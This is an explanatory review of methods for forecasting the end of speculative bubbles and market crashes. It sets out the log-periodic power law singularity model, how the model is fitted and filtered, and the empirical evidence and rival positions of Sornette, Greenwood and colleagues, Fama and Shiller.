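# Forecasting when bubbles end and markets crash from signs of self-reinforcing growth: methods, track record and failures

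## What counts as a bubble, a crash and a forecast

A speculative bubble is a period in which the price of an asset, such as a share, a house or a barrel of oil, rises mainly because people expect it to rise further. Some bubbles end in a crash, while others deflate over years or just stop growing. Economists have disagreed for decades about whether anyone can recognise a bubble before it is over. Since the 1990s, some physicists have joined them, asking more specifically whether we can predict when a price will stop rising from the way it has been rising.

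The best-known positive answer comes from Didier Sornette and his colleagues at ETH Zurich. It relies on a difference between two kinds of growth, which is easiest to see in logarithms.

### Steady growth and accelerating growth

Market analysts usually work with the logarithm of a price. The return over a period is the percentage change in the price. The log return is the change in the log price, and for small changes the two are nearly equal. On a log scale, equal percentage changes cover equal distances, so a rise from 100 to 200 covers the same distance as a rise from 1,000 to 2,000. A price that gains the same percentage every year therefore plots as a straight line. If the yearly percentage keeps rising, the line bends upward.

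Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, illustrate this with a population that initially grows at 2 per cent a year. The table applies their arithmetic to a starting price of 100 and compares constant growth of 2 per cent with a growth rate that doubles every time the price doubles.

| Price | Log price | Year reached, constant 2% growth | Year reached, accelerating growth | Growth rate from then on, accelerating case |
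|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 200 | 5.30 | 34.7 | 34.7 | 4% |
| 400 | 5.99 | 69.3 | 52.0 | 8% |
| 800 | 6.68 | 104.0 | 60.6 | 16% |
| 1,600 | 7.38 | 138.6 | 65.0 | 32% |
| 3,200 | 8.07 | 173.3 | 67.1 | 64% |

At a constant growth rate, each doubling takes 34.65 years, and the price can keep doubling indefinitely. In the accelerating case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total time approaches 34.65 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 69.3 years as the number of doublings grows without limit. The price would therefore have to become infinite by year 69.3. No real price can do that, so this pattern has to end by then, and in practice somewhat earlier. Year 69.3 is the critical time, written t_c, and growth of this kind is faster than exponential.

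The two paths are identical up to year 34.7, so until then an observer could not tell from the price which one the market was on. The end date also depends entirely on the rule. If the growth rate stopped climbing at 8 per cent, the price would continue to grow exponentially and nothing special would happen in year 69.3. The arithmetic proves that acceleration cannot last, but evidence is needed to establish whether real markets follow such a rule for long enough to reveal the end date. Sornette's group looks for that evidence by fitting the log-periodic power law singularity (LPPLS) model, which adds ever-faster oscillations to the accelerating curve, and estimates t_c from the fit.

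### Why a rise might feed itself

In an ordinary market, negative feedback slows a price rise because the higher price puts buyers off and tempts owners to sell. With positive feedback, the higher price brings in more buyers, whose buying raises it again.

Imitation is one source of self-reinforcing growth. Investors who are unsure what an asset is worth follow other investors. Fund managers have a further reason to imitate, because firms commonly judge them against the industry average. Sornette and Woodard (2009) point out in *Financial Bubbles, Real Estate bubbles, Derivative Bubbles* that this makes it hard for a manager to stay out of an investment that competitors have embraced, even if she expects it to turn out badly.

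Trend followers buy because the price has gone up, and they need no opinion about value. Some trading rules similarly call for selling as prices fall. One was portfolio insurance, a hedging strategy popular with large funds in the 1980s, which Sornette and Cauwels argue made the crash of 19 October 1987 considerably worse.

Borrowing may be the most powerful of the three, because it brings in money that buyers did not have. A house that has risen in price is better security for a loan. Banks lend more against it, buyers bid with the larger loans, and the bids raise the value of the security again. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) reports that near the peak of Japan's bubble in 1990, banks were lending more than properties were worth because they expected the value to catch up soon. Rising prices also hide bad loans. In the United States, subprime borrowers in difficulty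 could refinance or repay early as long as their houses were gaining value, and the defaults came when they no longer could.

Changes that come from feedback of this sort are endogenous, meaning that the market produces them itself, while exogenous changes come from outside news or shocks. A crash can involve both, since a fragile market may fall on news that a sturdier one would withstand, and the two are hard to tell apart. In a 2016 discussion filmed by Chicago Booth Review, the behavioural economist Richard Thaler cited the 1987 crash, when share prices fell by more than 25 per cent between a Thursday and the following Monday although, in his words, "nothing happened". Eugene Fama, the economist most closely associated with the idea that prices reflect all available information, replied that people were talking about a coming recession. The recession did not come, but investors could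 not have known that.

If feedback does drive a market, it ought to leave traces, and researchers have looked for three families of them:

- Growth acceleration is a rise in the percentage growth rate of the price itself, as in the table.
- Endogeneity of trading is the extent to which trading sets off more trading, which Filimonov and Sornette, in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012), estimated for futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies.
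- Collective coupling is the degree to which traders or assets move together, which Harmon and colleagues, in *Predicting economic market crises using measures of collective panic* (2011), gauged by the fraction of stocks that rise or fall on the same day.

The usual measure of endogeneity is the branching ratio, which the review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) describes as the number of events that any parent event generates. At a ratio of 0.5, one outside event leads to an average of two events, including itself; at 0.9, it leads to ten. Coupling depends on how many stocks move the same way, not on how far they move, so it can be high on quiet days. It might therefore give warning before a crash.

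### A bubble, a danger and a date

The everyday definition of a bubble depends on what people expect, which nobody can observe directly, so each researcher substitutes something else. Sornette and Cauwels define a bubble as faster-than-exponential price growth, whether the asset is expensive or cheap, so a price can collapse at the end of a bubble while still below the asset's fundamental value. Thaler defines a bubble as a price above any rational valuation, and Fama responded by asking for the test. Shiller (2014), in *Speculative Asset Prices*, describes a social epidemic in which news of price rises spreads enthusiasm from person to person. Econometricians use statistical tests for explosive prices, and *Are cryptocurrencies real financial bubbles?* (2026) compares one of them, by Phillips, Shi and Yu, with Sornette's approach.

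Two experienced investors can agree on prices and still disagree about whether a market is in a bubble, because they define the term differently. In January 2026 the investor Jeremy Grantham wrote that the American stock market had been in bubble territory for a prolonged period. His firm defines a bubble as a price two standard deviations above its long-run trend after inflation (Grantham 2026, *Valuing AI*). In the same month Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager and former finance professor, said that the market was not in an AI bubble because one of his four signs was missing: companies were still buying back more of their own shares than they were selling.

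Even when people agree on a definition, "it's a bubble" can mean that a bubble exists, that it will end badly, or that it will end by a given date. People often shift between these claims, but evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

By November 2026 Lamont had changed his mind. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, reports that he now saw all four signs (overvaluation, a belief in further gains, share issuance and inflows of new money) and put the chance of a bubble at 70 per cent. His estimate concerned only whether a bubble existed, and he was not calling a top. Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, reports that economists at Cambridge and London Business School used language models to score 170 years of articles in *The Economist* for signs of speculation. They estimated a 97 per cent probability that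 an AI bubble existed in September 2026. That estimate does not support the "bursting" in the title, because a bubble that exists in September may burst in October or three years later.

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) is the clearest case of a claim about danger. It covers every episode since 1928 in which an American industry's shares at least doubled within two years and beat the market by 100 percentage points. It defines a crash as a drawdown (the fall from a peak to the following low) of 40 per cent within the next two years. Of 40 such run-ups, 21 ended in a crash. The probability of a crash was 20 per cent after a run-up of 50 per cent relative to the market, 53 per cent after a run-up of 100 per cent, and 80 per cent after a run-up of 150 per cent.

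A warning of a crash within two years differs from a forecast of its date only in the width of the window, but that width matters to investors. In the episodes that did crash, prices peaked on average six months after the run-up first met the definition, so an investor who sold at the warning was right about the crash but missed an average gain of 30 per cent before the peak.

*Stocks are in a late-stage bubble and poised to crash 21%* (Ma, 2026) gives an example of an outright dated claim, which anyone can check. In September 2026, the consultancy Capital Economics forecast that the S&P 500 would end that year at 8,250 and then fall to 6,500 by the end of 2027.

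### Which event, and what counts as right

A forecast has to specify the event it predicts as well as the date. A fall from 8,250 to 6,500 is a drop of 21 per cent, well short of the 40 per cent that Greenwood and colleagues require for a crash. It would also leave the index only about 15 per cent below its level on the day the article appeared. If the index climbed to 9,000 in the spring of 2027 before dropping to 6,500, the forecast would be right about the level, but the drawdown would be 28 per cent, still below that threshold.

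A crash, a peak and a slowdown in growth are different events, and they can happen years apart in the same market. Sornette's group mostly forecasts changes of regime, a broader category than any of these. A change of regime is any lasting shift in how a price behaves, which can be a crash, a slow decline, a plateau or slower growth. *Diagnostics of Rational Expectation Financial Bubbles with Stochastic Mean-Reverting Termination Times* (2009) describes the end of a bubble as the time when a crash is most probable, but says the bubble may also end without a crash, in a new regime "with unspecified characteristics".

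The American housing market shows how the choice of definition can decide whether a forecast counts as correct. In June 2005 Zhou and Sornette posted a warning of radical change in the market by mid-2006. Prices did peak in mid-2006, but Sornette and Woodard recount that in many states they then levelled off and only later began to fall. The warning was correct almost to the month as a forecast of a peak or a change of regime, but it would have failed as a forecast of a crash by mid-2006.

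A forecast of a broadly defined event is more likely to be right by chance. On average, the industries in the study by Greenwood and colleagues went on to earn about as much as the rest of the market, so a forecaster who predicted "slower growth" after every doubling would have looked good without a model. That forecast would have been wrong for health-sector shares, which doubled between April 1976 and April 1978 and then rose by more than 65 per cent a year for three more years.

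A warning is a hit if the specified event follows within the specified time, and a false alarm if it does not. A miss is an event that happens without a warning. If we count each of the 40 industry run-ups as a warning of a crash, there were 21 hits and 19 false alarms. This count leaves out misses, which are crashes in industries that had not shot up beforehand. The economists who scored *The Economist* found that the financial press habitually raises false alarms, which they call "crying wolf".

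The base rate is how often the event happens, regardless of any signal. A method that forecasts no better than the base rate has no skill. A sophisticated model should do more than beat the base rate, because the size of the price rise can do that without a model. After prices double, the probability of a crash rises to 53 per cent.

It also matters whether a forecast was made before the outcome was known. In a backtest, researchers run a method on past data as though they did not know the outcome. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) does this for the Tehran stock exchange. It fits the LPPLS model only to prices from before the 2020 crash and obtains a critical time close to the real one, with an uncertainty of several weeks. However, the researchers had access to later prices and chose a market they knew had crashed. An advance forecast removes that advantage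 because the forecaster fixes the event, the asset and the dates, and publishes or verifiably seals them, before the outcome. The Capital Economics forecast is an advance forecast, whatever its merits.

### The three positions

Sornette and his colleagues hold that forecasters can date the end of a bubble, at least to a window in which the risk of a break is highest. Greenwood, Shleifer and You hold that forecasters can detect fragility but cannot call the peak. Fama holds that prices give no usable warning. He defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and he thinks nobody has found a systematic way to predict the decline. Shiller is closest to the middle position. He thinks bubbles are real and contagious but don't have to burst suddenly, so a bubble may have no clear end date to forecast.

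Like Fama, Greenwood and colleagues accept that a steep rise does not, on average, lead to unusually low returns. They disagree with him about whether a higher chance of a crash is worth knowing about when the average return is unremarkable, and about whether other signs, such as rising volatility and new share issues, can identify the run-ups that will end in a crash. They also find acceleration useful, which puts them closer to Sornette than to Fama on that point, but they do not use it to predict the date of a crash. The main dispute between the first two camps is whether the shape of a rise contains enough information to predict that date, or whether the date is a product of fitting a flexible curve to noisy prices.

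Fama's other objection is that a correct prediction may be luck. In a report carried by the public radio station WNIN (2013), he said that after each crash the media find somebody who predicted it and anoint that person, without going back over the earlier predictions. He said he would be convinced if Shiller could predict the next ten bubbles. Shiller thought he probably could, if he lived long enough. The test might take a long time, because the 40 industry run-ups span more than eighty years and many of them belong to the same few booms.

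## The case that the end of a bubble can be dated

Sornette and his colleagues build their case on the arithmetic of accelerating growth, in which the rule for the growth rate fixes the date when the price would become infinite. Mathematicians call such a point a finite-time singularity. In the earlier example the growth rate jumped each time the price doubled. A smooth version of the same rule is

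dp/dt = r p^(1+d)

where p is the price, t is time, r sets the pace and d is the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by p gives the percentage growth rate, r p^d. If d is zero, the growth rate is always r and the price grows exponentially. If d is positive, every rise in the price also raises the growth rate. Integrating the equation from a starting price p0 gives

p(t) = (p0^(−d) − d r t)^(−1/d)

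The price becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, which happens at t_c = 1/(d r p0^d).

If p0 = 1, r = 0.1 per year and d = 1, the critical time is ten years away and the formula simplifies to p = 10/(10 − t). After five years, an exponential price growing from 1 at 10 per cent a year reaches 1.65, while the accelerating price reaches 2. Steady growth of 14 per cent would also have led to 2. After eight years the prices are 2.23 and 5, and after nine they are 2.46 and 10. At ten years the exponential price is 2.72 and the accelerating price no longer has a finite value.

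The date is sensitive to r and d. Changing r from 0.1 to 0.08 would move t_c from 10 years to 12.5, and changing d to 0.5 instead would move it to 20. Real prices are noisy, and a few years of them are seldom enough to estimate either number well. A forecaster therefore needs more than acceleration to date the end of a bubble, and Sornette's group thinks the oscillations around the rising trend provide the extra information.

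### A formula from materials science

The idea came from research on how materials break. Sornette and others had used a curve that oscillates faster and faster to describe the sounds that composite materials give off as stress builds before they rupture, and had found similar patterns before earthquakes. In 1996 Sornette, Johansen and Bouchaud, in *Stock market crashes, Precursors and Replicas*, applied the same curve to the S&P 500 from July 1985 to the crash of October 1987.

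They compared three descriptions of the rise: steady growth of about 30 per cent a year, a plain power law (a smooth curve that steepens towards t_c), and a power law with oscillations. The plain power law reduced the variance of the errors by a factor of only about 1.1. Adding the oscillations reduced it by a factor of more than three and put t_c within a few days of the crash. James Feigenbaum and Peter Freund independently obtained very similar results at about the same time.

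The acceleration improved the fit very little, and most of the improvement came from the oscillations. They also gave the curve more freedom to follow the data, so critics later asked whether the pattern was in the prices at all. In *Crashes as Critical Points*, Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette accept that a plain power law is very hard to tell from exponential growth over a few years of noisy data, which is why they concentrated on the oscillating formula.

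### How imitation becomes a price

The 1996 paper drew an analogy between markets and breaking materials but only sketched the economics. Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette gave a fuller account. Their model includes rational traders, who hold an asset only if the expected return is worth the risk, and noise traders, who copy the people they know. A crash requires many people to sell at once, and the model shows how they could do so without anybody organising it, even though most of them have never met.

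Each noise trader is in one of two states, which we can read as buying (+1) or selling (−1). Trader i chooses a state by the rule

s_i = sign(K Σ s_j + σ ε_i)

The sum covers the traders whom trader i knows, K is the strength of imitation, ε_i is a private random impulse and σ is the size of such impulses. When K is small relative to σ, private impulses dominate and buyers roughly balance sellers. As K approaches a critical value, K_c, groups of like-minded traders merge into larger groups until a slight push can tip most of the market to one side. Physicists use the same mathematics for magnets, in which atoms align with their neighbours. On this view, the market is unusually ordered during a crash, because most traders act alike.

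Johansen and colleagues do not explain why imitation should strengthen. They assume that K drifts smoothly upward and reaches K_c at t_c. They also assume that the crash hazard rate, h(t), behaves in the same general way as the market's sensitivity to a push. The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that a crash happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Near a critical point the sensitivity follows a power law, which suggests

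h(t) = B′ (t_c − t)^(−α)

where B′ is a positive constant. A cruder version of the theory reaches the same formula from dh/dt = c h^δ, which is the equation for runaway growth with the hazard rate in place of the price.

The exponent α has to lie between 0 and 1, or the price would become infinite at t_c. The network does not guarantee this. If the traders sit on a square grid and each copies four neighbours, the sensitivity has an exponent of 7/4, which is too large. Johansen and colleagues avoid this problem by not requiring the hazard to match the sensitivity exactly. This is reasonable, but it means they restrict α to keep the price finite instead of deriving it from how traders behave.

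The hazard rate affects the price because the rational traders want payment for bearing it. Suppose that a crash would take 30 per cent off the price and that there is a 2 per cent chance of one this month. A holder breaks even on average only if the price rises by about 0.6 per cent in a month without a crash. If the chance of a crash goes up to 10 per cent, the necessary rise is a little over 3 per cent. In general,

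μ(t) = κ h(t)

where μ is the expected growth rate as long as no crash occurs and κ is the fraction of the price that a crash would destroy. The price accelerates because the danger is increasing.

Kirill Ilinski objected that this condition makes the expected return zero, whereas people buy into a bubble because they expect to gain. Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit replied in *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* that he had confused two averages. The average return is zero across all outcomes, including crashes, but it is positive and rising across only those in which the crash has not yet happened.

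In this model the expected return never turns negative, so there is no predictable decline of the kind Fama asks for, and even traders who know t_c cannot use it to beat the market. The original theory is therefore compatible with efficient markets, though the price can still be used to measure the growing risk of a crash.

Adding up the growth rate over time gives the log price. With h(t) as above, the result is

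ln p(t) = A + B (t_c − t)^m

where m = 1 − α and B = −κB′/m. The price itself is now finite at t_c, unlike the price in the opening example. It is the growth rate that becomes infinite.

### Where the oscillations come from

A square grid of equal traders produces only this smooth curve. Real markets contain individuals, pension funds, banks and whole currency blocs, so Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette also considered a network with many levels. They began with two linked traders, replaced the link with a diamond of four links and two new traders, and repeated the operation for every link. A few traders in the resulting network have very many contacts and most have only two. For such a network the exponent of the power law can be a complex number, and a power law with a complex exponent oscillates. The hazard rate then rises in waves, and so does the price:

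ln p(t) = A + (t_c − t)^m [B + C cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ)]

This is the LPPLS model. It describes the expected log price, and the market's daily noise comes on top.

Sornette and Cauwels describe another mechanism that does not need a hierarchy. Value investors buy when an asset looks cheap, trend followers join in and push the price too high, and value investors then sell until the price falls and trend followers sell too. In a bubble these swings become faster. Sornette and Cauwels also cite research on human groups, whose typical sizes increase by a factor of three to four at each level, from close family up to about 150 acquaintances. They suggest that the waves in prices somehow reflect this structure. The ratios do not match closely, since successive waves in the fits to past bubbles usually shorten by a factor of between two and three.

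The seven parameters are defined below. Filimonov and Sornette (2011) collected the limits from earlier studies in *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model*. The exception is the limit on t_c, which here only has to fall after the last price in the data.

| Parameter | What it describes | Usual limits |
|---|---|---|
| A | The log price that the curve reaches at t_c | None |
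| B | The strength of the acceleration | Below 0 for a rising bubble |
| C | The size of the oscillations | Between −1 and 1 |
| m | How late the acceleration comes | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| ω | How quickly the oscillations shorten | 6 to 13 |
| φ | Where in its cycle the wave starts | None |
| t_c | The end of the accelerating regime | After the last observed price |

Geraskin and Fantazzini (2011), in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know about Log Periodic Power Laws*, interpret the size of B as the rise in the log price, without oscillations, over the last unit of time before t_c. If time is in days and B is −0.03, the trend gains about 3 per cent on the last day. When m is close to 1, the log price is nearly a straight line, so growth is almost exponential. When m is close to 0, most of the acceleration comes just before the end. Growth would slow if m were above 1, and the price would go to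 infinity if m were negative. The phase φ has no economic content, since it changes if we measure time in weeks instead of days.

### Why a bubble may end without a crash

A bubble can reach t_c without a crash, even though the hazard rate is infinite there, because the market spends so little time at the highest levels of danger. The probability of this is exp(−H), where H is the hazard rate added up over the whole bubble. As long as m is above 0, H is finite and the probability is greater than zero. The model depends on this result, because if a crash by t_c were certain, rational traders would sell beforehand and the bubble would unravel.

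Suppose that, in the model, a price rises from 100 to 200 along the smooth curve in 730 days, with m = 0.5, and that a crash would cut the price by 30 per cent.

| Days before t_c | Price | Growth per day | Chance of a crash per day | Chance of a crash before t_c, if none so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 730 | 100 | 0.05% | 0.16% | 90% |
| 240 | 134 | 0.08% | 0.28% | 73% |
| 60 | 164 | 0.17% | 0.55% | 48% |
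| 10 | 184 | 0.41% | 1.4% | 24% |
| 1 | 195 | 1.3% | 4.3% | 8% |

The risk of a crash on any given day rises throughout the bubble, but the chance of a crash at some point before t_c falls because fewer days remain. A bubble that is still going 60 days before t_c is slightly more likely to reach t_c without crashing than to crash first.

Calling t_c the most probable time of a crash means only that the last day before it is the single most dangerous one. Most crashes come earlier. In the table's example, 81 per cent of such bubbles would crash more than 60 days before t_c, 9 per cent would crash in the last 60 days and 10 per cent would not crash at all, although Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette write that a crash well before t_c is "not very likely". Other values of m and κ would change these proportions, but t_c would still be useful mainly as a warning about a bubble that has already survived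 for a long time.

The theory describes the market only up to t_c, the time when the bubble ends, and does not specify what change of regime follows. In 1997 its proponents registered a prediction of turmoil for late October. The American market had one very bad day but did not crash. They counted this as a bubble that had ended safely, which the theory allows.

### Reading a date from the waves

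The cosine completes a cycle each time ω ln(t_c − t) falls by 2π, so the time left until t_c shrinks by a factor of exp(2π/ω) from each peak to the next. For ω = 8, that factor is about 2.19. If one peak comes 240 days before t_c, the next three come about 110, 50 and 23 days before it.

An observer who does not know t_c can estimate it from the gaps between peaks. After three peaks, she has seen gaps of 130 and 60 days, a ratio of 2.17. If the gaps continue to shrink by that ratio, the remaining gaps add up to 60/(2.17 − 1), or about 51 days, so the critical time is about 51 days after the third peak. This calculation does not require an estimate of r or d, which is why Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette think that a fit can "lock in" on the oscillations when the overall acceleration is too vague to give a date.

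The calculation depends on dating the peaks accurately. If the observer places the middle peak ten days too late, the gaps become 140 and 50 days and t_c falls only 28 days after the third peak. If she places it ten days too early, t_c falls 98 days after the third peak. Sornette's group fits the whole curve to every daily price instead of relying on a handful of peaks, but the example shows roughly how far a small disturbance can move the date.

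If the oscillations come from something general about markets, the shortening factor ought to be similar in different bubbles. In their survey of eight falls in share prices and currencies between 1929 and 1998, Johansen and colleagues found factors between 2.2 and 2.8 in every case but one, the Swiss franc in 1985, for which it was 3.4. They wrote that the agreement "cannot be accidental". (The 1996 paper reports 1.5 to 1.7, but it counts half-cycles. Squaring those figures gives 2.3 to 2.9, which is consistent with the later ones.)

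The consistency is the best early evidence for the theory, but it is weaker evidence about dates. The researchers ended each fit at the highest price before the fall, which they could identify only afterwards. For 1929, the fitted t_c is in March 1930, several months after Wall Street reached the low point of the crash.

In *Crashes as Critical Points*, the same three researchers also tested how early they could estimate t_c, the date the bubble ends, by cutting off the data at successive points before the crashes of 1929 and 1987. The fits began to settle on the right period about a year before the 1987 crash, but only about four months before the 1929 crash. Each set of data gave several possible dates, usually later than the crash itself. The researchers regard this lateness as support for their theory, which allows a crash before t_c but not after it.

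### Fitting the curve

To apply the model, an analyst chooses a stretch of prices and looks for the values of the seven parameters that minimise the sum of squared differences between the curve and the log prices. For years this search was the weakest part of the method, because the sum has many local minima, where a combination of values fits better than similar combinations but not best overall. A computer could stop at any of them, so two searches of the same data could return different dates.

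Filimonov and Sornette removed much of the problem with some school trigonometry. They split the cosine into two parts:

C cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ) = C1 cos(ω ln(t_c − t)) + C2 sin(ω ln(t_c − t))

The new constants C1 and C2 absorb the phase φ. Once t_c, m and ω are fixed, ordinary linear regression gives the best A, B, C1 and C2 directly, so the computer searches three parameters instead of four. Removing φ from the search also removes many of the false minima, which arose because a slightly wrong ω could make up for a slightly wrong φ.

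They tried the new procedure on the Shanghai stock index from 1999 to 2011, moving a six-month window through the data. They never found more than three distinct minima in a window, and most of the windows that qualified as bubbles had only one. They also recommend fixing t_c at each possible date in turn and finding the best fit for that date. The resulting plot shows whether one date fits clearly better than the others or many fit almost equally well. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* still used the same scheme in 2025.

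Even when a search reliably finds the best curve, that curve may be meaningless. Filimonov and Sornette acknowledge that the fitting always gives some answer, so they discard any fit whose parameters fall outside the limits in the table. Gerlach, Demos and Sornette (2018), in *Dissection of Bitcoin's Multiscale Bubble History from January 2012 to February 2018*, also require at least 2.5 oscillations within the data if the oscillations are large enough to matter. With ω = 8, a window that opens 240 days before t_c does not meet this condition until about 34 days before t_c, so on short windows the filter leaves little time for a warning. *The 'COVID' Crash of the 2020 U.S. Stock Market* (2021) adds a test of whether the gaps between price and curve tend to close, as they should if the curve describes the trend.

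The filters make the method stricter, but according to the same study of the 2020 crash, they are based on evidence from earlier bubbles, so a fit passes if it resembles bubbles that researchers have already fitted with this model. The filters also vary between studies. Filimonov and Sornette allow ω from 6 to 13, which means that successive waves shorten by a factor of 1.6 to 2.8. Gerlach and colleagues allow ω from 4 to 25, which corresponds to a factor of 1.3 to 4.8.

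One condition is that the fitted curve should never slope downward, because a downward slope would imply a negative hazard rate and so a negative probability of a crash. The curve meets this condition only if the oscillations are small enough relative to the acceleration, which roughly means that m|B| must be at least ω|C|. Gerlach and colleagues accept fits in which m|B| is only half of ω|C|, so the curve can slope downward for a while.

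Two critics raised this problem because many of the published fits have falling stretches. In *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011) call the point "well taken and convincing" and propose to sort bubbles into those that obey the payment condition and those that do not. The formula can then still describe prices, but the explanation in terms of crash risk no longer applies to bubbles that do not obey the condition.

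The same paper tests whether the procedure can recover a known end date. The researchers used the LPPLS formula to generate 240 days of artificial prices, with t_c set at day 300, and added a lot of random noise. Across 200 such series, the average estimate was day 296, with a standard deviation of about 20 days. That is precise enough to be useful when the end is still 60 days away.

The test assumes, however, that prices follow the formula, so it cannot show whether real prices do. The test is also easy in one respect, because the chosen parameters make the trend rise almost fortyfold in 240 days. And the oscillations are so strong that the artificial bubble would have failed the filter Gerlach and colleagues later used.

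### From many fits to a window

The result of a single fit depends on the start date of the data, and nobody knows when a bubble began. Sornette's group therefore repeats the fit for many start dates, and often many end dates, and looks at the spread of the results.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2009) applied this method in *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2005-2007 and 2008-2009 Chinese stock market*. They ended the Shanghai index data on 10 October 2007 and moved the start from October 2005 to May 2007 in steps of five trading days, which gave 124 windows. Seventy-two of the fits passed the filters, and each gave a value of t_c. The researchers marked the range from the 20th to the 80th percentile of these dates, and a wider one from the 5th to the 95th. The market peaked on 16 October, inside both ranges but only six days after the last price they had used.

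The range from the 20th to the 80th percentile contains 60 per cent of the fitted dates, but this does not mean it has a 60 per cent chance of containing the end of the bubble. The fits use largely the same prices, so they can agree closely and all be wrong. Sornette and Cauwels nevertheless describe one of their oil forecasts as giving an 80 per cent probability that the correction would fall within a shaded zone. Testing is needed to show whether such windows contain the true date the stated percentage of the time, and the group later sealed forecasts in advance to test this.

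Sornette's group also expresses the uncertainty in other ways. One is to cut the errors of the first fit into blocks of, say, 25 days, shuffle the blocks, add them back to the curve and fit the new series. Repeating this shows how much t_c might have changed with different noise. Gerlach and colleagues sort the fitted dates into clusters and treat each cluster as a separate scenario, which is less misleading than an average when half the fits give a date next month and half give one next year.

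Another approach measures how widely the pattern appears, without estimating an end date. The LPPLS confidence indicator is the fraction of time windows ending on a given day whose fits pass the filters. *Detection of Chinese Stock Market Bubbles with LPPLS Confidence Indicator* (2019) uses 141 windows for each day, so if 47 fits pass, the indicator is 0.33. Gerlach and colleagues calculate three versions, with windows of 30 to 120 days, 100 to 240 days and 200 to 720 days, because a month-long bubble would not show up in two years of data. *Real-time Prediction of Bitcoin Bubble Crashes* (2019) points out that each day's value depends only on earlier prices, so an analyst could have computed it at the time.

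An indicator value of 0.33 means that the pattern appears in a third of the windows, each of which has a different start date. Despite the indicator's name, this is not the probability that a bubble exists. Neighbouring windows differ by only a day or so, so the 141 fits provide far fewer than 141 independent pieces of evidence. The value also depends on the filters, so the same data may give 0.33 in one study and 0.5 in another.

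### Bubbles in reverse

The model also applies to falling prices. If B is positive, the curve falls faster and faster towards t_c, which Sornette's group calls a negative bubble. Selling lowers the price, which leads to more selling. The fall should end at t_c, often in a rebound. Sornette and Cauwels find a positive bubble in the S&P 500 before the 2008 financial crisis and a negative one during it.

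*Bubble Prediction of Non-Fungible Tokens (NFTs)* (2022) computes separate positive and negative indicators. It groups the fits by the sign of B, and each indicator is the fraction of its group that passes the filters. A high value of the positive indicator is a warning of a fall, and a high value of the negative indicator suggests a recovery.

The group distinguishes negative bubbles from anti-bubbles, although both are declines. In an anti-bubble, the critical time is in the past, at the peak, and the oscillations lengthen as time passes. Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit fitted this pattern to the Japanese stock market in the nine years after its high at the end of 1989.

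### What the authors claim and what they disclaim

The claims have varied in strength. In 1999 Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit wrote that every major crash they knew of from the previous two decades that followed an extended bubble had shown the oscillations. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) extends the claim to "essentially all crashes" in developed and emerging markets. Jiang and colleagues more cautiously propose that analysts can diagnose a bubble before it ends and that the end has "a degree of predictability". Their claim is the one to test, because it is modest enough that it could be true but still contradicts both rival positions.

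*Detection of financial bubbles using a log-periodic power law singularity (LPPLS) model* (Shu and Song, 2024) attributes the fall in American shares from January 2022 to growing instability within the market. It treats inflation, higher interest rates and the war in Ukraine as possible triggers. If this is right, a forecaster could have anticipated the fall without foreseeing any of those events.

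The authors do not claim that a crash is certain at t_c, and they do not say how far prices will fall.

They also exclude crashes that come from outside news. In *Clarifications*, Sornette and colleagues cite a count of 49 exceptionally large drawdowns, of which Johansen and Sornette classified 25 as endogenous, 22 as exogenous and 2 as part of Japan's long decline. The paper then says that about two-thirds of crashes are endogenous, but the full count supports only about half. For stock indices alone, 19 of 31 are endogenous, which reaches two-thirds only if we leave out the Japanese cases.

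According to Geraskin and Fantazzini, the evidence that prices had accelerated before the endogenous crashes came from fitting this same model. If a crash counts as endogenous only when the model fits well, then a crash without the pattern is classified as exogenous and never counts as a miss.

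## The case that fragility can be detected but not dated

In the LPPLS model, the risk of a crash rises as a particular date approaches. A steep price rise might instead lift the risk to a higher level and leave it there. Greenwood and colleagues found that 21 of 40 American industries crashed within two years of such a rise. A constant risk of about 3 per cent a month would produce that result. The base rate for any industry over two years is 14 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent a month. An investor who noticed the change would know that the risk was about five times its usual level, but she could not tell when the crash would come. Under a constant risk, a market that has survived for a year is no more likely to crash in the next month than it was in the first.

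### What followed 40 steep rises

Greenwood and colleagues sorted American companies into 48 industries and searched their monthly returns from 1926 to 2014 for large rises. An industry entered the sample in the first month when its two-year rise was large enough. It also had to be up by at least 50 per cent over five years, which excluded most recoveries from earlier slumps. The researchers then did not count that industry again for two years.

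Their definition of a crash includes a gradual fall of 40 per cent, but most of the crashes were sudden. In 17 of the 21, the industry lost at least 20 per cent in a single month.

The researchers repeated the exercise with smaller and larger rises, and with industry sectors in other countries. Each row of the table covers rises of at least the size shown, so the rows overlap.

| Rise over two years, both in total and relative to the market | American run-ups | Share that crashed | International run-ups | Share that crashed |
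|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, whatever the earlier return | – | 14% | – | 24% |
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

The crash rate rises at every step in both samples. A doubling in price almost quadruples the risk in the United States but only roughly doubles it in the international sample, because the base rate there is much higher.

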